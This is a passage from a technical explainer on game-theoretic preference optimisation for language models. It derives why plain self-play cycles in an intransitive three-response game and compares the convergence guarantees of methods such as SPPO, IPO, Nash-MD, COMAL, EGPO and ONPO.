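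$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y}\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_t$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The same rule also follows from asking for the policy that maximises

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

so each round looks for a policy that beats the last one without moving too far from it. This penalty differs from the reference-policy penalty described earlier, because here the anchor moves along with the model. As the steps become very small, the update turns into the replicator equation.

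Liu and colleagues started every method from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). With a step size of 1, the first step goes as follows:

| Response | Starting probability | Win rate against the policy | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.200 | 39% | 1.477 | 0.178 |
| $b$ | 0.500 | 46% | 1.584 | 0.478 |
| $c$ | 0.300 | 64% | 1.896 | 0.343 |

Response $c$ gains because it beats $b$, which makes up half of the policy's answers. It keeps gaining while $b$ is common enough. But as $b$ becomes rarer and $c$ more common, $a$ starts to win more often because it beats $c$. Once $a$ is more common than $c$, $b$ recovers and the cycle repeats.

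### Why the policy never gets closer

After that first step, the policy beats its predecessor 50.9% of the time. It is also further from the Nash policy $\pi^*$, at least in KL divergence, as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t)$ rose from 0.1220 to 0.1267.

This is no accident of the starting point. Every response scores exactly 50% against $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ scores exactly 50% against every response and therefore against every policy. In continuous time, where the replicator equation applies, the rate of change of the divergence is

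$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) = -\sum_y \pi^*(y)\Big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big] = -\Big[P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big] = 0$$

The policy can neither approach the Nash policy nor move away from it. From the starting point above, the probability of $b$ would swing between about 10% and 52% forever.

Discrete steps are worse. Putting the update into the definition of the divergence gives

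$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}\Big] - \frac{\eta}{2}$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average of the exponents. The average exponent here is $\eta/2$, because a policy always scores 50% against itself. So the right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if all responses in the policy score the same. Similarly, a straight step along the tangent to a circle ends outside the circle.

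In this game, the only policy that uses all three responses and gives them equal scores is the Nash policy. The divergence therefore can't level off, and with a fixed step size it grows without limit. Close to the Nash policy, at the step size of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues used, each loop takes about 100 steps and is about a fifth wider than the last. Eventually the policy spends nearly all its time close to a single response before moving to the next. Smaller steps slow this drift but never reverse it, because the inequality holds for every step size.

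(Exploitability behaves less neatly. In the first step it falls slightly, from 14.0 to 13.8 percentage points, even as the divergence rises. It goes up and down within each loop, so a short run of falling exploitability does not show that a policy is settling.)

Both results hold well beyond this game. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied a large family of continuous-time learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. They proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, then from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The path depends on the learning rule, but the players circle under every rule in the family. The proof uses a constant of motion, which for multiplicative weights amounts to the KL divergence above.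 It also uses the fact that the flow preserves volume when described by differences in accumulated payoffs, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that, with discrete steps, play moves away from such equilibria and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. The result also holds for shrinking step sizes and for players who use different rules from one another. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play doesn't even stay within a reasonable distance of the equilibrium, although one of its main theorems doesn't cover ordinary rock-paper-scissors. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that strategies still diverge when the players update on sampled choices, which is closer to how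 language models train.

Self-play can improve a model and circle in the same run. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also covered games whose equilibria leave some options out. In these games, play first abandons the options that no equilibrium uses, then circles among the rest. For example, if the three-response game had a fourth response that lost to all the others, self-play would eliminate it while continuing to circle among $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the only equilibrium is a single option, play converges to it. So on a prompt where one response beats every other, this kind of self-play settles on that response, even if the others beat one another in a circle.

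### The average settles, but nobody deploys it

Although the policy itself never settles, the even mixture of all the policies along the way gets close to the Nash policy. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the update and adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_1(y)} = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(y \succ \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Z_t$$

The left side is at most $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$, because no probability exceeds one. Each $\log Z_t$ is at most $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. And the average of a response's win rates against $T$ policies is its win rate against their even mixture, $\bar\pi_T$. Rearranging then gives

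$$P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) - \frac12 \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

A response that beat the policy round after round would end up with a probability above one, which is impossible. So no response can have beaten the policy much more than half the time, averaged over the rounds.

In the three-response game, 5,000 rounds at a step size of 0.3 guarantee that the average has an exploitability below 3.9 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the last term of the bound, which more rounds do not reduce. A step size of 0.05 improves the guarantee to 1.3 points. The best step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the bound then shrinks at the same rate. The last term does not always limit how good the average can get. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proved that, for gradient descent with fixed steps in games where each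 player has two options, the average's exploitability still approaches zero even though the play itself moves away from the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras also object that researchers commonly describe such methods as "converging" when the play does the opposite.

The same habit appears in work on language models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, write in their summary that their method provably approximates the Nash equilibrium, but their theorem is about the mixture of all its policies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that self-play fine-tuning converges. Their game is different, between a model and a reward function, but their analysis has the same gap. They measure convergence on the averaged policy and the averaged reward, while their algorithm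 returns the last policy.

A developer could in principle use the average by keeping every model from the run and picking one at random for each prompt to write the whole response. Liu and colleagues object that this means serving all the models at once, and they know of nobody who has done it. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 rounds. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes about 3 gigabytes and 42 copies take about 126. Averaging the models' parameters would require only one copy, but a neural network with averaged parameters does not produce averaged probabilities, so the guarantee would not apply. Training a new model to imitate the mixture might work, but it would require another training run and introduce some error.

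Averaging also includes the early policies, and in a run of three rounds the untrained starting model supplies a third of the average. If training mostly improves the policy steadily and circles only a little, the average will be worse than the final policy. The guarantee is also almost useless for runs this short. The starting model can easily give a long reply a probability of $e^{-100}$, which makes the first term of the bound enormous. Even with the best step size, getting the bound for such a reply down to 5 percentage points would take 20,000 rounds.

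### The same step inside the training methods

A language model can't apply the multiplicative weights update directly. The scaling factor $Z_t$ is a sum over every possible response, and developers can only change a model's parameters, not set its probabilities one by one. The methods differ mainly in how they get round this. It helps to write the update in terms of the change in log-probability:

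$$f(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

The most direct method is Swamy and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which treats a response's win rate against the current policy as a reward and optimizes it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wu and colleagues point out that when each prompt gets a single complete response, the underlying rule reduces to Hedge, also called multiplicative weights.

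Wu and colleagues' own method has almost the same name and goes by SPPO. It samples several responses to each prompt, has the judge compare them all with one another, and uses the results to estimate each response's win rate. It then replaces $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$ and fits the change in log-probability by least squares:

$$\Big(f(y) - \eta\big[\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2$$

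A response becomes more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half the time. The constant approximates $\log Z_t$ well for small steps because a policy's average win rate against itself is ½. In the worked step above, the true $\log Z_t$ was 0.5046 and the constant would be 0.5. The difference of 0.0046 is exactly how much the KL divergence grew, so SPPO is closest to the exact update where the outward drift is slowest.

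Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) avoids $Z_t$ altogether by working with pairs. Subtracting the equation for one response from that for another cancels the scaling factor. IPO samples two responses from the current policy, asks the judge for the winner $y^+$ and the loser $y^-$, and minimises

$$\Big(f(y^+) - f(y^-) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2$$

It isn't obvious that this gives the same update, since the target is always $\eta/2$ however good the two responses are. But the judge sometimes prefers one and sometimes the other, and for a given pair the target averages out at $\eta[P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12]$. Minimising the squared error over all the opponents $y'$ that the policy produces then gives

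$$f(y) = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) + \text{constant}$$

which is the multiplicative weights update. Developers originally used IPO once, on a fixed set of comparisons. Iterative IPO repeats it, with new samples from the latest model and that model as the new anchor, and so takes one step of the update per round.

With the IPO loss, each round fits one number $f(y)$ to each response, so it can only express a ranking, even when the judge's preferences form a circle. The method finds the ranking that best matches the judge's margins, with common responses counting for more, much as the Hodge decomposition separates a ranking from a circle. In the three-response game, the first round ranks $c$ above $b$ and $b$ above $a$. As the policy changes, so do the weights, and a different response comes first. The circle therefore appears only in how the rankings change from one round to the next.

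Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also works with pairs but replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, set out the method before testing it. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and in the notation used here, the target and the model's prediction for a pair of responses are

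$$\sigma\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\Big(\frac{f(y) - f(y')}{\eta}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the target, which again gives the multiplicative weights update. In theory, DNO returns the even mixture of all its policies, so the guarantee for averages applies. The practical version has a judge score several responses, together with one from a stronger teacher model, keeps only pairs whose scores are far apart, and trains on them with the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO). It then returns a single selected model instead of a mixture, and Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantees do not apply to this version.

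DPO is a widely used shortcut for the ordinary recipe, in which the model learns from winning and losing responses without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{f(y^+) - f(y^-)}{\eta}\Big)$$

This looks similar to the others, but it rests on the Bradley-Terry model and fits log-odds, which have no upper limit, instead of win rates, which can't exceed 100%. If the judge always prefers one response to another, nothing in the loss stops the model from moving all its probability to the winner.

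### What the methods did in the three-response game

Liu and colleagues ran several of these methods from the same starting point with a step size of 0.3. Given exact win rates, the multiplicative weights update moved away from the Nash policy and remained highly exploitable. Iterative IPO, which used only sampled comparisons, circled in the same way, as the algebra predicts. SPPO did too, despite its approximate constant. They did not run SPO or DNO on this game, but either would follow the same path if it carried out its step exactly. Two methods that add a pull towards a reference policy did settle, but only one settled on the Nash policy.

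Iterative DPO cycled between more extreme policies, which gave one answer almost every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round of DPO produces a policy that almost always gives one answer, the next set of comparisons favours whichever answer beats it, and the following round moves to that answer. With the loss as they write it, this explanation requires a nearly unanimous judge, but here the judge prefers $b$ to $a$ only 90% of the time. From a policy that almost always answers $a$, one exact round of iterative DPO would multiply the odds of $b$ against $a$ by $9^{0.3}$, or 1.93, compared with 1.13 for the multiplicative weights update. So iterative DPO probably took several rounds to switch from one answer to the next, and reached the extremes sooner than the other methods because it changes the policy more each round.

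Large steps can produce the same jumps in any of these methods. When Liu and colleagues trained a real language model with iterative IPO, they used a much larger step size, 500 in the notation used here. Exact steps of that size in the three-response game would put nearly all the probability on $c$ for one round, on $a$ for the next two, on $b$ for three and on $c$ again for six. Each answer lasts longer than the one before because its successor has become rarer in the meantime and needs more rounds to recover. The average over those twelve rounds would be 17% $a$, 25% $b$ and 58% $c$, and an opponent who always answered $a$ would still beat it 57.5% of the time. The theoretical bound is uninformative at this step size, since its last term alone exceeds 60 and exploitability can never be more than 0.5.

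But real training doesn't take exact steps. Liu and colleagues made three passes over each round's data at a very low learning rate, which probably leaves a model well short of the policy that would minimise the loss. That makes such jumps less likely, but it also means that neither the proof of circling nor the guarantee for the average applies exactly.

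## Which training methods settle, and what do they settle on?

Plain self-play cycles because each update responds to the current policy rather than the next one. The simplest remedy is to penalize moving away from a fixed reference policy, which makes training settle on a compromise between the reference and the Nash policy. Later methods try to avoid this compromise by updating the reference during training, or by correcting each step for what the opponent will do next. Nearly all the proofs assume exact updates, so they may not apply to training in practice.

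### A penalty for leaving a fixed reference

The penalty changes the replicator equation. A response still gains probability when it beats the current policy, but it loses some if the policy already favours it more than the reference policy $\mu$ does. The distance to the penalised equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$ then obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_t) = -\Big[P_\tau(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_t)$$

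In the three-response game without a penalty, the right side was zero and the policy orbited forever. With the penalty, the bracket is never negative, because $\pi^*_\tau$ earns at least half of the penalised payoff against any opponent, and the last term shrinks the distance at a rate of at least $\tau$. The equilibrium is also unique, because a policy that started at a second one would stay there, but by the equation its distance from the first would have to shrink.

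The drawback is that $\pi^*_\tau$ can lose. Solving the three-response game with the reference at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gives:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Equilibrium ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| So large that the policy stays at the reference | 20%, 50%, 30% | always $c$ | 64.0% |
| 1 | 18%, 47%, 34% | always $c$ | 63.3% |
| 0.1 | 27%, 28%, 45% | always $c$ | 52.9% |
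| 0.01 | 36%, 27%, 37% | always $a$ | 50.5% |
| 0 | 36%, 27%, 36% | none | 50.0% |

A penalty of 0.01 costs only half a percentage point here, but a weak penalty also pulls weakly, so training takes longer to settle.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed, takes discrete steps. It first blends the current policy with the reference, then does a multiplicative weights update from the blend, using win rates against the blend:

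$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2$$

The first term is the pull towards equilibrium, and the second is an error from taking discrete steps. With a fixed step size, the bound stops improving at about $2\eta/\tau$. If the step size shrinks as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the distance after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The bound does not get worse when the reference gives some responses tiny probabilities, which is useful because every long reply has one. Nash-MD also needs only the current model and the reference, while fictitious play, an older method, has to keep all past policies because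 it trains against their mixture.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) uses the same blend as its starting point but takes win rates against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

This makes it easier to run, because developers can sample from the current policy directly, whereas the exact blend requires a sum over every possible response. As Liu and colleagues set it out, INPO adds the reference to the IPO loss and minimises

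$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\mu(y^+)}{\mu(y^-)} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^-)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

INPO's original analysis assumed that no policy in the run moves too far from the reference. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody verified this and that it is not easy to ensure. Liu and colleagues' proof for the exact update does not need this assumption. They show that each step multiplies the distance to the penalised equilibrium by at most $1 - \eta\tau/2$, provided that $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2 + 0.5)$. This literature calls shrinking by a constant factor "linear" convergence. It is eventually faster than any rate like $1/T$, but it can still be slow. At $\tau = 0.1$ and the largest permitted step size, the bound on the distance takes about 70 steps to halve and falls by only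 3% in three steps.

### Moving the reference

Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm (COMAL) removes the compromise by repeating the penalised game. It solves the game with the starting model as the reference, makes the solution the new reference, and solves the game again. By the formula for the penalised equilibrium, each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})/\tau\big)$$

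This is the multiplicative weights update with step size $1/\tau$, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. That one change reverses the outward drift. Taking logarithms and averaging over the Nash policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \frac{P(\pi^* \succ \pi_{t+1})}{\tau}$$

where $Z_t$ is again the scaling factor. Averaging the same logarithms over $\pi_{t+1}$, which scores exactly ½ against itself, gives $\log Z_t = \frac{1}{2\tau} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t)$. Substituting this,

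$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[P(\pi^* \succ \pi_{t+1}) - \tfrac12\Big]$$

The bracket is never negative, because a Nash policy wins at least half the time. The distance therefore never rises, and it falls by at least the size of each move. If each update is pictured as a step along a tangent to a circle, plain self-play uses the tangent at the step's starting point and lands outside the circle, while COMAL uses the tangent at the step's end point and lands inside.

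The total movement can't exceed the starting distance, so the moves must shrink toward zero, and Liu and colleagues show that the policy then approaches a single Nash policy. In the three-response game with $\tau = 0.1$, the distance falls from 0.122 to 0.021 after the first round and to 0.004 after the second. COMAL works with any penalty above zero, so the penalty can stay fixed during training.

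The theorem gives no general convergence rate, and it assumes that some Nash policy gives a positive probability to every response the starting model can produce, which Liu and colleagues call a mild assumption. Their proof also covers approximate solutions, but the permitted error starts very small and shrinks as $1/t^4$. In the three-response game, it is below a billionth of a unit of KL divergence in the first round. Looser solutions may also work, but the theorem does not cover them. In their language-model run, Liu and colleagues simply replaced the reference after 12 iterations, once progress had stalled.

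Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use the same idea with a different inner step. Their method, MPO, treats the reference as a magnet. Each inner step maximises the win rate against the current policy, minus one penalty for leaving the reference and another for leaving the current policy:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; P(\pi \succ \pi_k) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_k)$$

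For small enough steps, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ with each step. Repeatedly moving the magnet to the new equilibrium then brings the policy to the Nash policy of the game without the penalty. Wang and colleagues prove this for a starting policy that gives every response nonzero probability, but the Nash policy doesn't have to do so.

The version they run on language models differs in a way that undermines the argument. To avoid storing a third model, they also freeze the opponent, and replace both opponent and reference with the current policy at fixed intervals. Between replacements, exact steps then produce policies of the form

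$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\exp\big(s\,P(y \succ \mu)\big)$$

where $s$ grows from zero towards $1/\tau$. That is a plain multiplicative weights update away from $\mu$, with step size $s$. Carried out exactly on the three-response game, it would spiral outward however long the interval was. Wang and colleagues found that refreshing the reference works better in practice than keeping it fixed, but their runs of three or four rounds were too short to reveal a slow circle.

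### Looking one step ahead

COMAL's update uses win rates against a policy that does not exist yet, which is why each round needs an inner loop. Extragradient methods guess that policy instead. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, EGPO, takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then goes back and takes the real step with those win rates:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

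$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})\big)$$

The trial step is the same as INPO's update. With exact win rates, the distance to the penalised equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $(1-\eta\tau)^T$ times the starting distance. Each update requires two rounds of sampling and judging.

The theorem requires $\eta \le 1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With $\tau = 0.1$, halving the distance takes about 50 updates for three responses and about 14,000 for 1,000 responses. A language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses to a prompt. Zhou and colleagues also show that EGPO can get within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in the bare game, in a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$. This result uses a very weak penalty and a reference that gives every response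 the same probability. Such a reference would produce gibberish, so developers who start from a trained model can't rely on the result.

Optimistic methods save the second round of sampling by using the previous round's win rates as a forecast. The update works out as

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\big[2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\big] + \text{constant}$$

With the correction, a response whose win rate is falling gains less probability than it would under plain multiplicative weights. In the three-response game, $c$ does well while $b$ is common, but its win rate drops as $b$ gets rarer, so the correction slows $c$'s growth before it overshoots.

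In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues apply this update to language models and call it Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). They prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks as $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for plain self-play. They state the bound as $4\sqrt{D}/T$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one, but this can't be right when $D$ is large. For example, if one of two responses always beats the other but starts with a probability of $e^{-100}$, then $D$ is 100. At their step size of ½, the winning response's log-odds rise by ¼ per round, so it needs about 400 rounds to become common. The average policy over those rounds has a gap close to 1, while the formula gives 0.1. Replacing $\sqrt{D}$ with $D$ removes the conflict and keeps the $1/T$ rate.

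Zhang and colleagues also show that the last policy converges linearly if there is only one Nash policy. Their proof relies on earlier work, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the constants in that work are very poor. The older guaranteed rate contains the factor $n^{-3/\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of responses and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability in the Nash policy. In the three-response game, $\varepsilon$ is 3/11 and the factor is about 0.000006.

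Chen and colleagues' December 2025 proof replaces this factor with $\varepsilon^3$, which is about 0.02 in the same game. They study optimistic multiplicative weights, the same update as ONPO's on paper, and show that the last policy converges linearly to a Nash policy of the bare game after an initial period. They don't assume that the Nash policy is unique, because they expect preference games to have infinitely many. For example, if a Nash policy uses two interchangeable phrasings of an answer, it can split the probability between them in any way. Among the Nash policies, training approaches the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

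In exchange they assume full support, meaning that some Nash policy gives a positive probability to every possible response.

### Is full support plausible for a language model?

If the Nash policy gives every response some probability (full support), every response scores 50% against it, as in the three-response game. If you add a fourth response that loses to the other three, no Nash policy uses it and the theorem no longer applies. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to misspelt, irrelevant and unfinished replies, many of which any sensible judge would rank below a good answer. The full-support assumption also fails on every prompt where one response beats all the others.

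The full-support assumption is hard to satisfy, even among good answers. With an even number of responses, it fails for almost every set of win rates, because the equations that set all the scores to 50% have a solution only by coincidence. Two responses, for instance, satisfy it only if they tie. With an odd number $n$, and margins drawn independently and symmetrically around zero, the chance of full support is $1/2^{n-1}$. For three responses that is 25%, the chance that random verdicts form a cycle. For 21 responses it is about one in a million. Real judges mostly rank responses consistently, which makes full support even rarer.

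You could defend the assumption by applying it only to the responses left after training eliminates the bad ones, though Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the elimination stage, and they list the restriction as a limitation. Mertikopoulos and colleagues did show that, in continuous time, players abandon responses that no equilibrium uses. Chen and colleagues' convergence rate also gets worse as the Nash policy spreads over more responses. If it covers 1,000 responses, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.001 and $\varepsilon^3$ is at most a billionth.

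COMAL's theorem makes the same assumption, which seems too strong to call mild. The methods may still converge without full support. Even plain multiplicative weights settles on the winner when a prompt has one clear winner. The theorems don't settle what happens on prompts where several good answers form a circle and many worse ones lose to them, which is also the most natural way for a circle to arise. ONPO's uniqueness theorem covers some of these prompts, but with the poor constants. Chen and colleagues also mention a 2024 proof by Yang Cai and others that, for a broad class of methods including this one, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has two options.

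### What sampled training inherits

A practical run replaces exact win rates with a sample of verdicts, and the exact new policy with a few gradient steps on a neural network. EGPO has a theorem about the first of these approximations. If each estimated win rate has independent, unbiased noise of size $\sigma$, the distance to the penalised equilibrium stops shrinking at a floor of at most

$$\frac{4\sigma^2\log(3n)}{\tau}$$

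In the three-response game with $\tau = 0.1$, estimating each win rate from 25 comparisons puts this floor at 0.88, while the reference is only 0.10 from the equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over the untrained model. Lowering the floor to 0.009 takes about 2,500 comparisons per win rate. More comparisons don't help with position bias, which violates the assumption of unbiased noise.

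The second approximation can stop a method from converging. INPO, ONPO and SPPO define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss, but a real run only partly completes the minimisation. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on artificial games, representing policies as tables of probabilities when there were 10 responses and as neural networks when there were 100. With 10 inner steps per update, SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged on the small games, although its exact update is the same as ONPO's. Like EGPO, it took one gradient step per update instead of running an inner minimisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that 10 inner steps may have been too few, but the three methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as those without inner loops. They lacked the resources to test their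 method on a language model.

The one-step approach also has a gap between theory and practice. EGPO's theoretical loss compares pairs of responses drawn evenly from everything the model could write, and nearly all of those are nonsense. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model with extra randomness, choosing each word fragment from the ten most likely.

Nash-MD changes in practice too. In the theorem, the reference's weight in the blend is $\eta\tau$, which falls towards zero as the step size shrinks. Munos and colleagues' practical version keeps the weight at a constant $\beta$ and updates the model with a policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method. If that training settles, it settles on a policy satisfying

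$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\exp\big(P(y \succ \tilde\pi_\beta)/\tau\big)$$

where $\tilde\pi_\beta$ is the blend. Unless $\beta$ is zero, this is generally not the penalised equilibrium, in which each response's probability depends on how often it beats $\pi$ itself. At $\beta = 1$ it is simply the best penalised reply to the reference.

Step sizes are also often far outside the proven range. Liu and colleagues again used a step size of 500 in one of their INPO runs on a language model, with a penalty of about 0.0007. At that penalty, their theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.0013, nearly 400,000 times smaller, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the run, even if the low learning rate kept the actual changes small. The theorems still explain why some updates spiral outward and others inward, which is a good reason to try the second kind, but developers have to measure whether a given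 model has settled.

### Letting one player answer second

Another way to remove the circling is to change the game. In Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the players move in turn. A Leader gives a response $y$, and a Follower sees it before giving its own response $y'$. With $\pi$ for the Leader's policy and $\omega$ for the Follower's, the objective is

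$$\max_\pi \min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] + \tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega, \omega_{\text{ref}}) - \tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu)$$

with the Follower's KL term averaged over the Leader's responses. Without penalties, the Follower picks whatever beats the response in front of it, so the Leader gains nothing by randomising. In the three-response game, the Leader wins 10% of the time with $a$ or $b$ and 20% with $c$. It therefore always answers $c$, and the Follower replies $a$.

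This Leader does poorly in the ordinary preference game, because a model that always answered $a$ would beat it 80% of the time. But it offers the least exploitable single response, which is a reasonable goal if users expect the same answer every time. When one response beats all the others, the Leader chooses it, as the Nash policy would. If the Follower is fed its own answers, it goes from $c$ to $a$ to $b$ and back to $c$, so someone who dislikes the first answer soon sees the alternatives. Pásztor and colleagues argue that this suits a model trained on the pooled preferences of many people but used by one person at a time.

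With both penalties above zero, and references that give every response some probability, the solution is unique. You can see why by solving for the Follower first. Given $y$, it faces an ordinary reward problem in which the reward of $y'$ is $P(y' \succ y)$. Substituting its best penalised reply gives each of the Leader's responses a fixed score:

$$V(y) = -\tau_F \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)}\Big[e^{-P(y \succ y')/\tau_F}\Big]$$

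The Leader's problem is then also ordinary reward maximization, with $V$ as the reward. Neither reward depends on the policy it trains, which removes the cause of cycling. In practice, the two policies learn at the same time, so the Leader's score changes as the Follower improves, and the solution is only approximate.

Risk-sensitive games change the payoff instead of the order of play. They address Horwitz and colleagues' point that an average win rate hides differences between people. A simple version subtracts a penalty for how much the win rate varies between people. Suppose half of the users always prefer $y$ to $y'$ and the other half always prefer $y'$. Each response has a win rate of 0.5, with a variance of 0.25 between people. If the penalty is 0.4 times the variance, each player receives $0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$ instead of 0.5.

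The payoffs now add up to 0.8, but they add up to 1 on a pair where all users are indifferent. One player's gain is no longer the other's loss, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply and the 50% guarantee is lost. The convergence proofs above also rely on a constant total, so they would need replacing. A developer may still prefer this objective, since the 50% guarantee never protected the users who hate the winning answer.

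### Convergence results compared

The table lists what the theorems cover. "Exact" means that the result requires exact win rates and exact policy updates.

| Method | What converges | To which point | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average of all policies | Nash policy of the bare game | Exact; suitable step size |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Penalised equilibrium | Exact; shrinking step size |
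| INPO | Last policy | Penalised equilibrium | Exact; small step size |
| COMAL | Last policy, with no stated rate | Nash policy of the bare game | Full support; each penalised game solved almost exactly |
| MPO, as analysed | Last policy | Nash policy of the bare game | Each penalised game solved closely; opponent updated at every step |
| EGPO | Last policy | Penalised equilibrium | Step size limited by the number of responses; noise leaves an error |
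| EGPO with a weak penalty | Last policy | Close to a Nash policy of the bare game | Exact; uniform reference |
| ONPO | Average of all policies | Nash policy of the bare game | Exact |
| ONPO | Last policy | Nash policy of the bare game | Exact; only one Nash policy |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last policy | Nash policy closest to the start | Exact; full support |
| Stackelberg learning | Not a convergence result: the solution exists and is unique | Leader–Follower equilibrium | Both penalties above zero; references cover every response |

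## How did league training deal with cycles in games?

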